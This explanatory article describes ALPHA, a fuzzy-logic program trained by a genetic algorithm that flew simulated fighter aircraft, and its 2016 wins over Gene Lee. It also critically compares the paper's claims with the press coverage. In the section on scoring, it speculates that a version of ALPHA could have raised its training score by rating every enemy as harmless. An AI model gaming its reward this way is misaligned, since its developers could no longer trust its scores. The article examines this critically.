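# ALPHA, the Fuzzy-Logic AI Pilot That Beat Gene Lee in Simulation

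## Fuzzy control and simulated air combat before ALPHA, to May 2015

ALPHA was a computer program that flew groups of simulated fighter aircraft. Nick Ernest's company Psibernetix began work on it in May 2015 with the University of Cincinnati and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It became famous in June 2016, when the university announced that ALPHA had repeatedly shot down Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel, in a simulator. It attracted interest partly because it ran on fuzzy logic, a form of reasoning in which a statement such as "the enemy is close" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Control engineers had used fuzzy logic since the 1970s. In WVXU's *UC grad beats Air Force simulated sparring match*, Ernest called ALPHA "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem". He had worked out its main ideas on a simpler problem as a doctoral student.

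### Why simulators needed better opponents

ALPHA's first role was to play the enemy for pilots in training (Ernest and Cohen, 2016, *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*). Air forces want computer-flown opponents largely because of money. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis on generating air combat behaviour, describes budgets that left air forces with fewer aircraft to train in, while a steady run of deployments required pilots at full readiness. Practice in a simulator costs a fraction as much as flying.

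Opponents in air combat simulations have usually been scripted. Developers interview experts, turn the answers into a conceptual model and then program it as a decision tree or a finite state machine (a list of modes with conditions for switching between them), according to Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*. Some knowledge is lost at each handover. The work is also slow because it needs a training specialist, a subject expert and a programmer. Toubman cites an estimate that developers reuse only 10 to 15 percent of the finished models.

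A script covers only the situations its writers anticipated. If a pilot does something unexpected, the simulated enemy may react wrongly or not at all, and trainees who notice the pattern start to exploit it instead of practising the intended skills. Instructors then have to control the opponents by hand. Before ALPHA, the Air Force Research Laboratory had its own program for flying simulated opponents, which Ernest and Cohen report Lee could easily defeat.

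Ernest kept the if-then rules, but his apply by degrees and cover every combination of inputs. A search program fills in most of them.

### From a measurement to a command

A fuzzy inference system is a set of if-then rules whose words have numerical meanings. The following example, with invented numbers, is a system that sets how sharply an aircraft turns away from an enemy based on the enemy's distance and closing speed.

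The system starts from measurements. Suppose the enemy is 40 km away and closing at 350 metres per second.

Membership functions, which are curves that give the degree to which a word applies, then convert each measurement into degrees of truth. For example, "close" might be fully true at 20 km or less and fall in a straight line to 0 at 70 km, with "far" as its mirror image. An enemy at 40 km is then 0.6 "close" and 0.4 "far". Similarly, "fast" might rise in a straight line from 0 at 200 metres per second to 1 at 700, with "slow" as its mirror image. An enemy flying at 350 metres per second is then 0.3 "fast" and 0.7 "slow".

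All the rules now fire together, each with its own strength. In fuzzy logic, AND needs a numerical meaning. Gorton and colleagues describe the usual choice, which is to take the smaller of the two degrees.

| If the enemy is | Then | Strength of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| close (0.6) and fast (0.3) | turn hard, 90 degrees | 0.3 |
| close (0.6) and slow (0.7) | turn gently, 30 degrees | 0.6 |
| far (0.4) and fast (0.3) | turn gently, 30 degrees | 0.3 |
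| far (0.4) and slow (0.7) | hold course, 0 degrees | 0.4 |

Two rules lead to the gentle turn, and the stronger one counts, so the gentle turn gets a weight of 0.6. A weighted average can then combine the results into one number: (0.3 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0) ÷ (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4), or about 35 degrees.

An ordinary script that treats 40 km as the limit of "close" changes its behavior abruptly at that distance, and a pilot who discovers the limit can stay just outside it. In the fuzzy example, by contrast, moving the enemy out to 41 km changes the turn by less than half a degree. But the fuzzy controller is still deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output, so a patient opponent might learn to predict it too.

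### Letting a genetic algorithm write the rules

Anyone can fill in four rules by hand. With hundreds of them, nobody knows the right entries, and Ernest left most of the choice to a genetic algorithm, a search method that scores many candidate solutions, combines and alters the best, and repeats. For that the rules have to fit into a form that a computer can cut up and recombine. Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch (2015), in *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control*, show how with a small table of nine rules. Two inputs, X0 and X1, can each take three values, and each cell holds the output:

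| | X1 is 1 | X1 is 2 | X1 is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X0 is 1** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **X0 is 2** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **X0 is 3** | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Reading the cells row by row gives the string 012123133. Each digit encodes one rule. The sixth digit, 3, means "if X0 is 2 and X1 is 3, the output is 3".

The algorithm starts with a population of random strings. It builds a controller from each one, runs it through a simulation and records a score. High-scoring strings become parents. If the algorithm cuts 012123133 and a second, invented string, 330211002, after the fourth digit, it can join the front of the first to the back of the second to get a new rule base, 012111002. Occasionally it also changes a digit at random, which introduces rules that neither parent had. Additional digits can shift the end points of the membership functions, so the algorithm can adjust the definition of "close" at the same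 time as the rules that use it.

The algorithm needs only a score for the whole performance, so no one has to identify which rule was at fault in a lost fight. But it requires many simulation runs, because every string in every generation has to be tested.

### Why one large system fails

Longer strings make the search harder, and the strings lengthen very fast as inputs are added. Ernest and colleagues work through a controller with four inputs, each sorted into four words, and one output with five possible words. With a, b, c and d for the numbers of input words and n for the number of output words, they count

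a × b × c × d × n = 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,280 rules.

Now suppose that the first two inputs have no bearing on the choice among four of the five outputs. Two smaller systems can then do the same work. One takes the first two inputs and either gives the fifth output or passes the decision on; the other takes the remaining two inputs and picks among the four. Writing i for those four outputs, the count becomes

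a × b × (n − i + 1) + c × d × i = 4 × 4 × 2 + 4 × 4 × 4 = 96 rules.

Both totals are higher than an engineer would expect, because the formulas count every pairing of an input combination with a possible output. An ordinary rule base has one rule for each input combination, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 rules for the single system and 16 + 16 = 32 for the split one. Splitting the system therefore reduces the number of rules eightfold instead of thirteenfold. The argument for splitting still holds, because each new input multiplies the number of rules in the system it joins. A fifth input with four words would add 768 rules to the single system and only 48 to the split one.

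Ernest called the general form of this idea a genetic fuzzy tree. In such a tree, small connected fuzzy inference systems each handle part of a decision, and a genetic algorithm trains them all at once.

A tree of small systems may be unable to express the right response to one input if that response depends on an input in a different system. Ernest and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly trained tree can never beat a perfectly trained single system that connects every input to every output, but they argue for the tree on the grounds that nobody can train the single system. Ernest and Cohen (2015), in *Fuzzy Logic Based Intelligent Agents for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, describe three precautions: putting related inputs on the same branch, adding links between branches where needed, and training the whole tree together. How well these work depends on the designer guessing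 correctly, before training, which inputs need to be considered together.

### LETHA

Ernest developed the method in his doctoral research at the University of Cincinnati, under Kelly Cohen, a professor of aerospace engineering there, and Corey Schumacher of the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Dayton Area Graduate Studies Institute funded the work. The research produced LETHA, the Learning Enhanced Tactical Handling Algorithm, which controlled a squadron of uncrewed aircraft on strike missions. *Learning of Intelligent Controllers for Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (Ernest, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) described an early version that arranged its fuzzy systems in a simple cascade. The paper of May 2015 presented the full tree.

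LETHA trained in HADES, a simulation that Ernest kept crude so that it would run fast. Four aircraft follow a fixed route across a flat map and destroy undefended targets, while missile sites and patrolling fighters shoot at the aircraft. Each aircraft can defend itself with a small stock of missiles or with a laser, which holds enough charge to fire for ten seconds and recharges slowly. Either weapon fails one time in ten, but LETHA does not receive this failure rate. In some areas, jamming stations cut the radio links between the aircraft.

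LETHA's decisions were therefore about defence: which weapon to use against each incoming missile, and when. Eight fuzzy inference systems shared them.

| System | Inputs | Output | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon confidence | Mission time left, known threats left | Act cowardly, normally or bravely | 9 |
| Weapon selection | The aircraft's laser state and missiles, laser's effectiveness against this threat | Missile or laser | 36 |
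| Laser control | Time to next target, enemy missiles in the air, squadron's missiles and laser state | One of five firing delays | 192 |
| Role assignment | The aircraft's laser state and missiles relative to the squadron's | One of four roles for use under jamming | 30 |
| Role weapon control (four systems) | Laser charge, laser delay, missiles left | Missile, laser, delayed laser, or laser then missile | 4 × 36 |

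Ernest added the confidence system after seeing the squadron destroyed with weapons unused. Even close to the exit, with a full stock of missiles and one threat left, an aircraft would fire only one shot at an incoming missile, and the squadron would be lost if that shot failed. In the "cowardly" setting, LETHA aims to fire twelve shots against a volley of six. Under jamming, the "laser then missile" option lets an aircraft point its laser at an incoming missile for one second before launching its own. The other aircraft can observe the laser, which signals that the incoming missile is already being dealt with.

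Splitting also loses some information. The laser control system receives the squadron's combined reserves but not each aircraft's, which affect it only through the shortest and longest delays that ordinary code calculates beforehand. Ernest and colleagues judged the lost detail minor compared with the computing time saved.

The rules take up 411 digits, and another 37 adjust the membership functions, for a string of 448. Ernest and colleagues put the equivalent single system at 6.58 × 10^14 digits. That figure is the product of the lengths of the string's ten sections. It is too high, because it counts the inputs of the four role systems four times and treats the 37 adjustment digits as rules. Counting each different input once gives roughly 30 million combinations, which is still too many for a genetic algorithm that has to fly every candidate through a simulation.

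The score for each flight guided the algorithm's search. A controller earned 2 points for using the laser on an enemy missile and none for using one of its own missiles, which slightly favoured the laser, a weapon that recharges. Destroying a threat earned 10 points, destroying a critical target 20 and finishing the mission 100. Losing a single aircraft deducted 40 points and ended the mission.

Training used six missions and ran for 80 generations, which took 30.47 hours on one laptop. In two of the missions, the squadron had no missiles, so that it would learn to survive on lasers. A poor controller whose weapons happened to work could outscore a good one, so Ernest and colleagues saved 44 strings that had come within 5 percent of the best score so far and flew each another 40 times. Their averages ranged from 1,031 to 2,073 points, so some had first scored well mostly by luck. The string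 with the highest average became the final controller.

They then flew LETHA 100 times on each of 12 missions not used in its training. Its success rate ranged from 91 to 100 percent depending on the mission and averaged 96 percent, and it succeeded in every run on three missions. An aircraft took about 7 milliseconds to choose a response to one missile. Ernest and Cohen report that when Psibernetix retrained LETHA with EVE, its own learning system, success on the same missions rose to between 98 and 100 percent and training took under two hours.

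These are good results, but the experimenters had partly fitted the test to the controller. They set the number of defensive missiles in each new mission using trial training runs of LETHA, with a required success rate of 90 percent, so a score in the nineties is a poor measure of how hard the missions were. The more interesting finding is that rules learned on six missions carried over to twelve others. Ernest and colleagues had no rival controller for comparison because they found no published method that they could easily adapt to the problem.

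HADES also left out most of what makes air combat difficult. The sensors were perfect, each aircraft had the arrival time of every incoming missile, and no aircraft could turn to evade one. LETHA did not control the squadron's route in this study, and Ernest and colleagues listed navigation as future work.

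## How ALPHA made decisions and was trained, 2015 to early 2016

ALPHA, a training opponent for pilots, used the same kind of tree as LETHA for a harder job. LETHA had flown ground-strike missions in a crude simulation, while ALPHA had to win air-to-air fights in AFSIM, the Air Force Research Laboratory's much more realistic combat simulation software. Ernest and Cohen published the main technical account in March 2016, when ALPHA was still in development.

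AFSIM realistically simulates the behavior of aircraft, sensors and weapons, although the models used with ALPHA did not copy any particular system. ALPHA received the combined sensor readings, including noise and possible failures. Each aircraft had its own network port for data and commands, which reproduced some of the software problems of running on real hardware.

### The published mission

Ernest and Cohen describe a mission in which ALPHA flies four red aircraft against two blue fighters. Blue also has an AWACS, a radar aircraft that provides a wide view of the battle.

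| | Blue | Red (ALPHA) |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2 | 4 |
| Missiles on each fighter | 4 long-range, 4 short-range | 4 medium-range |
| Missiles in total | 16 | 16 |
| AWACS | Yes | No |
| Starting position | 54 nautical miles (100 km) west of red | Over a defended coastline |

The fighters on both sides have identical mechanical performance. Red's radar covers 70 degrees to either side of the nose, so a red aircraft that turns away from an enemy loses it on radar. ALPHA starts with limited information about blue, which does not include the number of blue aircraft. The mission has no ground targets and no aircraft to escort. The aircraft fight entirely beyond visual range, using radar and missiles at distances too great for pilots to see each other.

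Ernest and Cohen call red handicapped, and each red aircraft was at a disadvantage against a blue one. But the two sides had the same number of missiles, and half of blue's were short-range, which matter little at these distances. It is hard to tell which side the set-up favoured overall. Blue could hit red from further away than red could hit blue, so ALPHA's red aircraft had to draw blue into a bad position before closing in.

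### From sensor data to commands

In this mission ALPHA used more than 150 inputs, including the position, speed and acceleration of the aircraft, estimates of missile range, which aircraft were visible, the ratio of enemies to friends, and the number of shots the enemy had taken. It also used past values of some inputs. It output movement and firing commands for each red aircraft. It did not yet control the more complex sensors, though this was planned.

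ALPHA turned its inputs into commands through five branches of fuzzy inference systems: high-level tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and defensiveness. Reilly (2016), in *Beyond video games*, the university's announcement of ALPHA, lists the same branches without situational awareness. Ernest and Cohen do not publish all the connections between the systems, but they give enough of them to follow a decision roughly from start to finish.

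Suppose a blue fighter turns towards a red one. The defensiveness branch calculates how threatened the red aircraft is from the positions and movements of both. The situational awareness branch often uses this figure, which can also change high-level tactics, such as the angle at which the red aircraft approaches or retreats. If blue has launched a missile, ALPHA uses the same figure to plan the evasive manoeuvre. The firing branch keeps evaluating possible shots even while the aircraft is evading. One of its rules is to fire if the launch computer's confidence is moderate and the accuracy of kill shots in the mission is very high.

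Where Ernest's team knew the best solution to part of the problem, they programmed it directly instead of using fuzzy logic. They could add other algorithms and common-sense rules in the same way.

### Measuring the threat

Ernest and Cohen explain only the defensiveness branch in detail. That branch uses two fuzzy inference systems in sequence to give each red aircraft a score from 0 to 100 percent for every enemy it faces.

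One system uses the horizontal distance between the two aircraft and the altitude of each to estimate the enemy's effective range. Altitude matters because a missile launched from higher up generally flies further. The other system combines this effective range with the enemy's bearing and horizontal turn rate, both relative to the red aircraft, to produce the defensiveness score.

As in LETHA, splitting the calculation requires fewer rules but loses some detail. A nearby enemy flying low and a distant one flying high may have the same effective range, and from then on the branch treats them alike.

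Ernest, Arnett and Phillips later measured this trade-off in *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023), training fuzzy controllers for a small battle in the computer game StarCraft 2. Merging the three systems that controlled a tank into one increased the tank's rules from 75 to 625 and gave a slightly better score by the end of training. A single system for every decision, with about 4.2 million rules, did much worse after the same amount of training. These were individual training runs, so the small difference may be chance, but the large one supports Ernest's original case for splitting the decisions among smaller systems.

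ALPHA used only the defensiveness score to decide which aircraft should evade when a missile's target was unknown, and when a red aircraft should fire defensively to force an enemy away. A defensive shot required the score to pass a set threshold.

ALPHA could adjust some of its behaviour during a fight. If the enemy kept escaping shots meant to kill, ALPHA saved missiles by changing the range at which it fired. If the enemy's missiles were better or worse than expected, it changed the factors behind the defensiveness score. The designers had built in these adjustments, and ALPHA did not write new rules in flight. Psibernetix planned to add a three-dimensional map of the area that each enemy weapon could reach, updated throughout the fight, and a separate measure of when to attack.

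### Training with EVE

EVE, the Psibernetix learning system that trained ALPHA, was also a genetic fuzzy tree. An ordinary genetic algorithm uses settings fixed in advance, such as how often digits change at random. *Self-optimized system and method using a fuzzy genetic algorithm*, a patent that appears to cover EVE's design, replaces these with a fuzzy controller that adjusts the settings during the search, based on how varied the population is and how scores have been changing. For example, a sensible rule would be to increase the random changes when the candidates have all become similar and their scores have stalled.

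Ernest and Cohen report that they trained EVE by applying it to itself. *Optimization with behavioral evaluation and rule base coverage*, a later patent from Thales, which went on to sell EVE, explains how such training can work in three layers. The bottom layer tries to solve standard test problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The middle layer searches for the rules and settings that help the bottom layer learn best. The top layer adjusts the definition of "best", weighing solution quality against the speed of finding the solution and the variety of candidates along the way.

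To train ALPHA, EVE created a population of versions, each with its own fuzzy systems, firing thresholds and formations. Every version flew in a separate copy of AFSIM, which ran the mission as fast as the processor allowed and stopped if the run went on too long. EVE then scored the versions, bred a new population from the results and repeated the process. Because the runs were independent, a computer could spread them across its processor cores.

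ALPHA first trained against the baseline controller, the Air Force Research Laboratory's older program, and learned to beat it consistently within the first months of development. EVE then trained new versions of ALPHA against fixed earlier ones. Reilly describes random versions competing against a manually tuned ALPHA, which may refer to this later stage.

Training against copies of itself gave ALPHA a better opponent, but one with a limited range of tactics. Ernest and Cohen still planned to add more missions and more varied opponents, some aggressive and others defensive. They recognised that human pilots might fly wasteful or even suicidal manoeuvres just to confuse the program. Psibernetix therefore built a simple interface that let people fly two blue aircraft against ALPHA, and used the results to adjust the program.

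### Why a clean win scored more than a lucky one

Ernest and Cohen write that a score based on kills, misses and losses would have been enough to produce a competent ALPHA. But it would give the same result to a victory in which red wins just before blue can shoot and one in which no red aircraft ever comes close to blue's missile range. To separate them, EVE continuously subtracted the defensiveness of every red aircraft from the score.

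Suppose, using invented numbers, that EVE subtracts defensiveness from the score once a second, counting 100 percent as one point. An aircraft that spends a minute at 80 percent loses 48 points, while one that spends it at 20 percent loses 12. The deductions stop when the fight ends, so the score rewarded both safety and speed. It also gave EVE information throughout a mission, whereas kills and losses are rare.

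This method has a possible loophole because the penalty came from a measure that was also part of ALPHA. If EVE could change that measure during training, a version of ALPHA could raise its score by rating every enemy as harmless. Ernest and Cohen do not say whether they kept the measure fixed for scoring. The penalties for losing aircraft would have limited the problem, since a version that ignored real threats would have its aircraft shot down.

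### Lee's advice

The ALPHA described in the 2016 paper was shaped by both training and human-designed tactics. Lee saw that the first generation of red ALPHA was competitive with a blue version of the program, but both sides often lost many aircraft. He and Psibernetix then developed tactics to compensate for red's weaker missiles and lack of AWACS, exploit blue's mistakes, and use red's numbers when the situation allowed.

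Reilly writes that such advice entered the program as defined terms, such as "close" and "far", as if-then rules using those terms, and as other specifications. In a December 2015 commentary, Ernest and Cohen explain that they could write obviously correct rules and expert strategies directly into a fuzzy controller and leave the rest to the learning system. According to Thales, a designer who only suspects that a rule is good can put it into the starting population, where the search can keep or discard it.

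With the revised tactics, red defeated blue while losing few or no aircraft. Ernest and Cohen do not separate the effect of Lee's advice from that of further training, so this large improvement cannot show how much ALPHA learned on its own.

### The pincer attack

The clearest example of ALPHA's teamwork is an attack from two sides. Ernest and Cohen label the red aircraft WOLF-1 to WOLF-4, with WOLF-1 furthest north and WOLF-4 furthest south.

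WOLF-1 and WOLF-4 begin the attack by climbing and approaching the blue fighters at wide angles from opposite sides. WOLF-2 and WOLF-3, in the middle, also climb but slow down to keep their distance from the oncoming blues.

WOLF-1 then fires a missile that is not expected to hit. The target can escape it, but only by turning away from WOLF-1. If WOLF-1 fires too early, the target has time to escape in another direction. If WOLF-1 waits too long, it will be too far inside the range of blue's missiles to turn back.

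The forced turn gives WOLF-4 an opportunity to fire. Its launch computer reports that the target could easily evade a missile, but does not account for WOLF-1's shot, which has cut off the best escape route. WOLF-4 fires twice, this time intending to kill the target.

While those missiles are in the air, WOLF-1 and WOLF-4 stay on the flanks and keep their wide angles so they can evade any return fire. If WOLF-4's missiles miss, both are in position to shoot again. If blue fires on them or the attack fails, WOLF-2 and WOLF-3, now high and fast, can move in.

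The manoeuvre depends on coordination. On its own, WOLF-1's shot would be a waste, and WOLF-4's would have little chance. The manoeuvre also requires blue to let red get around its flanks. In a mission where blue shot first, red instead had to evade several long-range missiles, and WOLF-3 kept its distance although nobody had fired at it. The blue fighters split up, and one flew too far forward while trying to get a close shot at WOLF-3. WOLF-4 turned back and fired at that fighter. When the other blue fighter came to help, WOLF-2 moved to block the way out. WOLF-4 destroyed the overextended fighter with a second shot, and WOLF-3 shot down the other. After four of the mission's six phases, red had still not fired a defensive shot, because no aircraft's defensiveness had reached the threshold.

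Both missions are chosen examples. Ernest and Cohen give no figures for how often either tactic worked, and left formal results to future publications.

### Proving properties of the rules

Before an air force can rely on software like this, engineers have to verify that it meets its specification and validate that the specification serves the intended purpose. Both are difficult for a program that learns, because nobody can test every situation it might encounter. In their December 2015 commentary, Ernest and Cohen claimed that fuzzy logic gets around this problem by letting designers guarantee that the program will follow safety specifications and operating doctrines.

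According to the 2016 paper, Ernest's team could translate ALPHA's fuzzy systems into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "for every distance and every speed, the following holds". They could then give the translation to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and numerical conditions. The same algorithm made the translation and ran ALPHA's fuzzy systems, which lowered the risk of proving something about a model that differed from the actual program.

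The earlier example of an aircraft turning away from an enemy shows how such a proof works. Let c be the degree to which the enemy is "close" and f the degree to which it is "fast", so that "far" is 1 − c and "slow" is 1 − f. Suppose now that AND multiplies the two degrees instead of taking the smaller one, and that all four rules count. The four strengths then always add up to 1, and the turn in degrees is

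90cf + 30c(1 − f) + 30(1 − c)f + 0(1 − c)(1 − f) = 30c + 30f + 30cf.

An engineer might want to prove that the aircraft always turns at least 30 degrees when the enemy is within 20 km, where c is 1. The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a value of f between 0 and 1 that makes 30 + 60f smaller than 30. There is none, so the property holds at every closing speed, including those that nobody has simulated. The engineer might also hope that the aircraft never turns more than 45 degrees for an enemy over 45 km away. Here the solver could find a counterexample, such as an enemy 50 km away and closing at 700 metres per second. In that case c is 0.4, f is 1, and the aircraft turns 54 degrees.

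Ernest and Cohen describe what the method could do and suggest that the most useful properties to prove would concern how strongly each input affects the output. They do not name any property that they had proved for ALPHA.

Members of the team did publish proofs for much smaller systems. Tim Arnett, a doctoral student who contributed to ALPHA, wrote his 2016 master's thesis at Cincinnati on verifying genetic fuzzy systems. In *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, Arnett, Cook and colleagues applied a solver to a fuzzy controller that balances a pendulum upright. The controller's two inputs have seven words each, which divide its behaviour into 36 regions, each with a formula of the same form as above. The solver proved that in all 36 regions the controller pushes in the correct direction when the pendulum is tilted and moving further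 from upright. It also detected a bad rule that the researchers had inserted deliberately.

They also tried to prove that the pendulum always settles back to upright. Every simulated point met their test for stability, but the solver found violations in two regions. This left open whether the controller was stable, because a different mathematical test might still have succeeded. ALPHA is a far larger problem than a pendulum because it has over 150 inputs and an enemy that reacts.

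Ernest, Arnett and Phillips came closer to combat with their StarCraft controllers. They wrote four specifications for a controller that had already learned to win its battle, and the solver found that the controller violated three. In one case, the controller gave too high a priority to healing a soldier who was at full health and not under attack. The solver's counterexample led them to the faulty rule, and changing its output from "low" to "very low" fixed the problem. An advantage of fuzzy rules is that a designer can read them and correct one without retraining the whole system.

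Another specification prohibited the tank from firing if the blast would harm any friendly unit. After manual changes, the solver proved that the controller always obeyed this rule. The rule worked poorly in a test battle, where the tank held its fire while the enemy surrounded a friendly soldier, every soldier died, and the mission failed.

Proving how a controller's rules respond to inputs also doesn't guarantee the outcome. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips verified their controller's responses but not how the game then unfolds, so they could not prove, for example, that no friendly unit would die. Even if a solver proved that ALPHA never fires at an aircraft marked as friendly, ALPHA could still shoot down a friendly aircraft that its sensors had marked as an enemy. Proofs for ALPHA would also have to cover every value that it could change during a fight, and the ordinary code that worked alongside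 its fuzzy systems.

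## The simulated fights with Gene Lee and the claims of 2016

Lee first flew against ALPHA in October 2015, five months after Psibernetix started work on it. Ernest and Cohen's paper came out in the *Journal of Defense Management* in March 2016, and the University of Cincinnati announced the result on 27 June. Engadget's *Combat AI beats the Air Force's top tactical experts* (2016) appeared a day later, and newspapers, technology sites and the aviation press soon covered the story. Several of the best-known claims about ALPHA come from the announcement or the coverage, and the paper does not support all of them.

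### What happened in the simulator

Ernest and Cohen cover Lee's fights in one paragraph. Lee flew the blue side by hand and won easily when the baseline controller flew red. Against a more mature version of ALPHA, he never scored a kill despite repeated attempts, and red shot him down every time after a long engagement.

Lee flew on the same side against both programs, beating one and losing to ALPHA, so if the missions were alike, the different results came from how the programs flew. The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted a harder training opponent, and for Lee at least, ALPHA was one. He had flown against computer opponents since the early 1980s, and he told Reilly that an experienced pilot could usually beat them. After hours-long sessions against ALPHA, he went home "tired, drained and mentally exhausted".

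The size of ALPHA's advantage is harder to judge. Ernest and Cohen do not give the number of fights, the mission that Lee flew, the controls he used or any statistics. WVXU called the details "somewhat secretive", which may partly explain these omissions. Accounts also differ on where the tests took place. WVXU and the University of Cincinnati's *Engadget* (2020), a later news item about the project, put them at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, while The Washington Times (2016) reported that Lee had come to the university.

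The number of fights matters a lot when one side wins them all. Suppose the fights were independent and Lee had the same chance of winning each one. If he lost five out of five, his true chance of winning could still have been as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 10 straight losses the upper limit falls to 26 percent, and after 30 it falls to about 10 percent. More fights would also have given Lee more time to find a weakness he could exploit.

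The mission may also have put Lee at a disadvantage. In the one that Ernest and Cohen describe in detail, red has four fighters and blue has two. If Lee flew that mission, he had to control two aircraft at once or leave one to a program. Red's revised tactics had also beaten blue aircraft flown by a version of ALPHA, with few or no losses, so Lee may have done no worse on the blue side than the program did. Letting Lee fly red against a blue ALPHA would have been a simple way to check this, but Ernest and Cohen report no such test.

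Ernest and Cohen write that Psibernetix's own interface gave people "modest, but reasonable" control of the blue aircraft. They do not say whether Lee used it. The university's photographs show him in a flight simulator, but not how well it let him direct a second aircraft. Awkward controls would have slowed Lee down without affecting ALPHA, which sent its commands straight to the simulation. His easy wins over the baseline controller suggest that the controls were usable, though small delays probably mattered more against a better opponent.

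Ernest and Cohen call their results preliminary and say they planned "more formal and thorough" tests against people. In the June announcement, Ernest still listed tests against other trained pilots among the next steps. He also said the simulation needed more realistic models of aerodynamics and sensors, although both the paper and the announcement described it as high-fidelity.

### Lee's career

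Many reports presented Lee as a leading fighter pilot. The aviation publication AVweb ran the headline *Artificial Intelligence Outflies A Fighter Pilot*. New Atlas called him "a highly experienced fighter pilot", and Route Fifty's *When AI goes Top Gun* used similar words. Design News' *AI Beats Elite Fighter Pilots, Can Run on a Raspberry Pi* (2016) used the plural in its headline, although Lee was one pilot.

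Ernest and Cohen instead describe Lee as an air battle manager, an officer who watches the fight on radar and directs the fighters. They write that he had "controlled or flown in" thousands of intercepts, as a ground controller, as a mission commander aboard an AWACS and in the cockpits of several types of fighter. They do not say how many of those intercepts he flew, or that he was ever a fighter pilot by profession. He graduated from the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School, which Reilly compares to an advanced degree in air combat tactics, and taught adversary tactics as an "aggressor" instructor.

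Lee's background was relevant because ALPHA was built as an aggressor, which plays the enemy so that other crews can practise, and he had spent years learning what makes such an opponent convincing. Fights beyond visual range also depend heavily on a battle manager's skills, such as keeping track of several aircraft and judging when to press an attack or retreat. His defeat is weaker evidence of how ALPHA would perform against the best pilots in current service, who practise making these decisions while flying. Engadget's "top tactical experts" described Lee more accurately than "fighter pilot", although the plural was wrong.

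### Lee as adviser and co-author

None of the paper's six authors was independent of the program. Lee, who helped Psibernetix design red's tactics, is one of them. Two others worked for Psibernetix and two for the Air Force Research Laboratory, which sponsored the work. The sixth was Cohen, who had supervised Ernest's doctorate.

Lee's involvement with ALPHA mainly weakens his praise for it. Many reports repeated his description of it as "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen, which comes from the abstract of a paper he co-wrote about a program that used his ideas. Reilly told readers that Lee had supplied tactical advice, but Discover, New Atlas and Gizmodo's *AI Beats Air Force Colonel in Air Combat Simulation* left this out.

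Lee's role also makes it harder to generalise from his defeats, because tactics he helped to write might work especially well against someone who thinks as he does. A pilot with no connection to the project would have been a better test of how ALPHA coped with unfamiliar manoeuvres.

The defeats are less affected. The simulation determined whether a missile hit, so Lee's opinion of ALPHA could not change the outcome, and there is no sign that he held back. Knowing red's tactics from the inside should, if anything, have helped him. How much he knew at the time is uncertain, because Ernest and Cohen do not say whether he advised them before or after his fights.

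### What the announcement added

Reilly's announcement made broader claims than the paper had made three months earlier.

| | Ernest and Cohen, March 2016 | Reilly, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| People beaten | Lee; preliminary tests against people, with no other results | Lee, and "other experts" repeatedly |
| ALPHA's handicaps | Shorter-range missiles, fewer missiles on each aircraft, no AWACS | Speed, turning, missiles and sensors |
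| Number of aircraft | Red usually has more; four against two in the detailed mission | Not mentioned |
| Time to take in all sensor data and decide | 6.5 milliseconds | Less than a millisecond |

The wins over other experts would be the most valuable of these additions, since they would show that Lee was not a special case. But Reilly does not name the experts, count them or describe their experience, so they may have been serving fighter pilots or people who worked on the project.

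The handicaps in speed and turning were also new. In the paper's missions, the aircraft on both sides had identical mechanical performance. Reilly writes that ALPHA won with slower and less agile aircraft after Lee's first sessions, so the two accounts do not contradict each other. She does not say how large the handicaps were, and a 5 percent cut in speed would be a very different test from a 30 percent cut. Agility also matters less in a long-range missile fight than in a close one, although lower speed would make it harder to escape a missile.

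Reilly listed ALPHA's disadvantages without mentioning that it usually had more aircraft, which makes the result sound like a win despite an overall disadvantage. Ernest and Cohen had explained that the extra aircraft were meant to copy real training exercises and make up for red's weaker equipment. Design News went further than Reilly and reported that ALPHA could win "even when it is outnumbered". Ernest and Cohen write that red did not always have more aircraft, but they describe no fight in which it had fewer.

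The word "dogfight" came from the press, not from Reilly. Discover, New Atlas, Route Fifty and The Washington Times all used it, and the University of Cincinnati had adopted it by 2020. A dogfight is a close, turning fight between pilots who can see each other. ALPHA fought only beyond visual range, where success depends on radar coverage, missile range and position. Winning there is an achievement, but it is not evidence that ALPHA could out-turn a good pilot at close range.

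Cohen gave the story much of its appeal by telling Reilly that, "in terms of emulating human reasoning", ALPHA was to uncrewed aircraft what Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov was to chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning world champion, over six public games, with equal pieces and a complete record of the moves. Lee held no comparable title, the two sides had different equipment, and Ernest and Cohen published no record of his fights. The remark about human reasoning is also odd, because Deep Blue won largely by searching far more positions than any human player could. ALPHA's rules about "close" and "far" are much more like how people describe their own decisions.

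### How fast ALPHA was

According to Reilly, ALPHA could work out its plan and responses "over 250 times faster than ALPHA's human opponents could blink". The figure comes from a measurement of only part of what ALPHA did.

Ernest and Cohen timed ALPHA while it controlled four aircraft. It averaged 154 full cycles a second, or one every 6.5 milliseconds. In each cycle, ALPHA read and organised the sensor data, built a picture of the fight, and chose or changed its plan. Much of that time was spent receiving and interpreting data. When they timed only the calculations after that stage, ALPHA averaged over 1,100 cycles a second, or about 0.9 milliseconds each.

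Reilly does not give the length of a blink. If it lasts a quarter of a second, the ratios are

full cycle: 0.25 s ÷ 0.0065 s ≈ 38

decision step alone: 0.25 s × 1,100 per second = 275.

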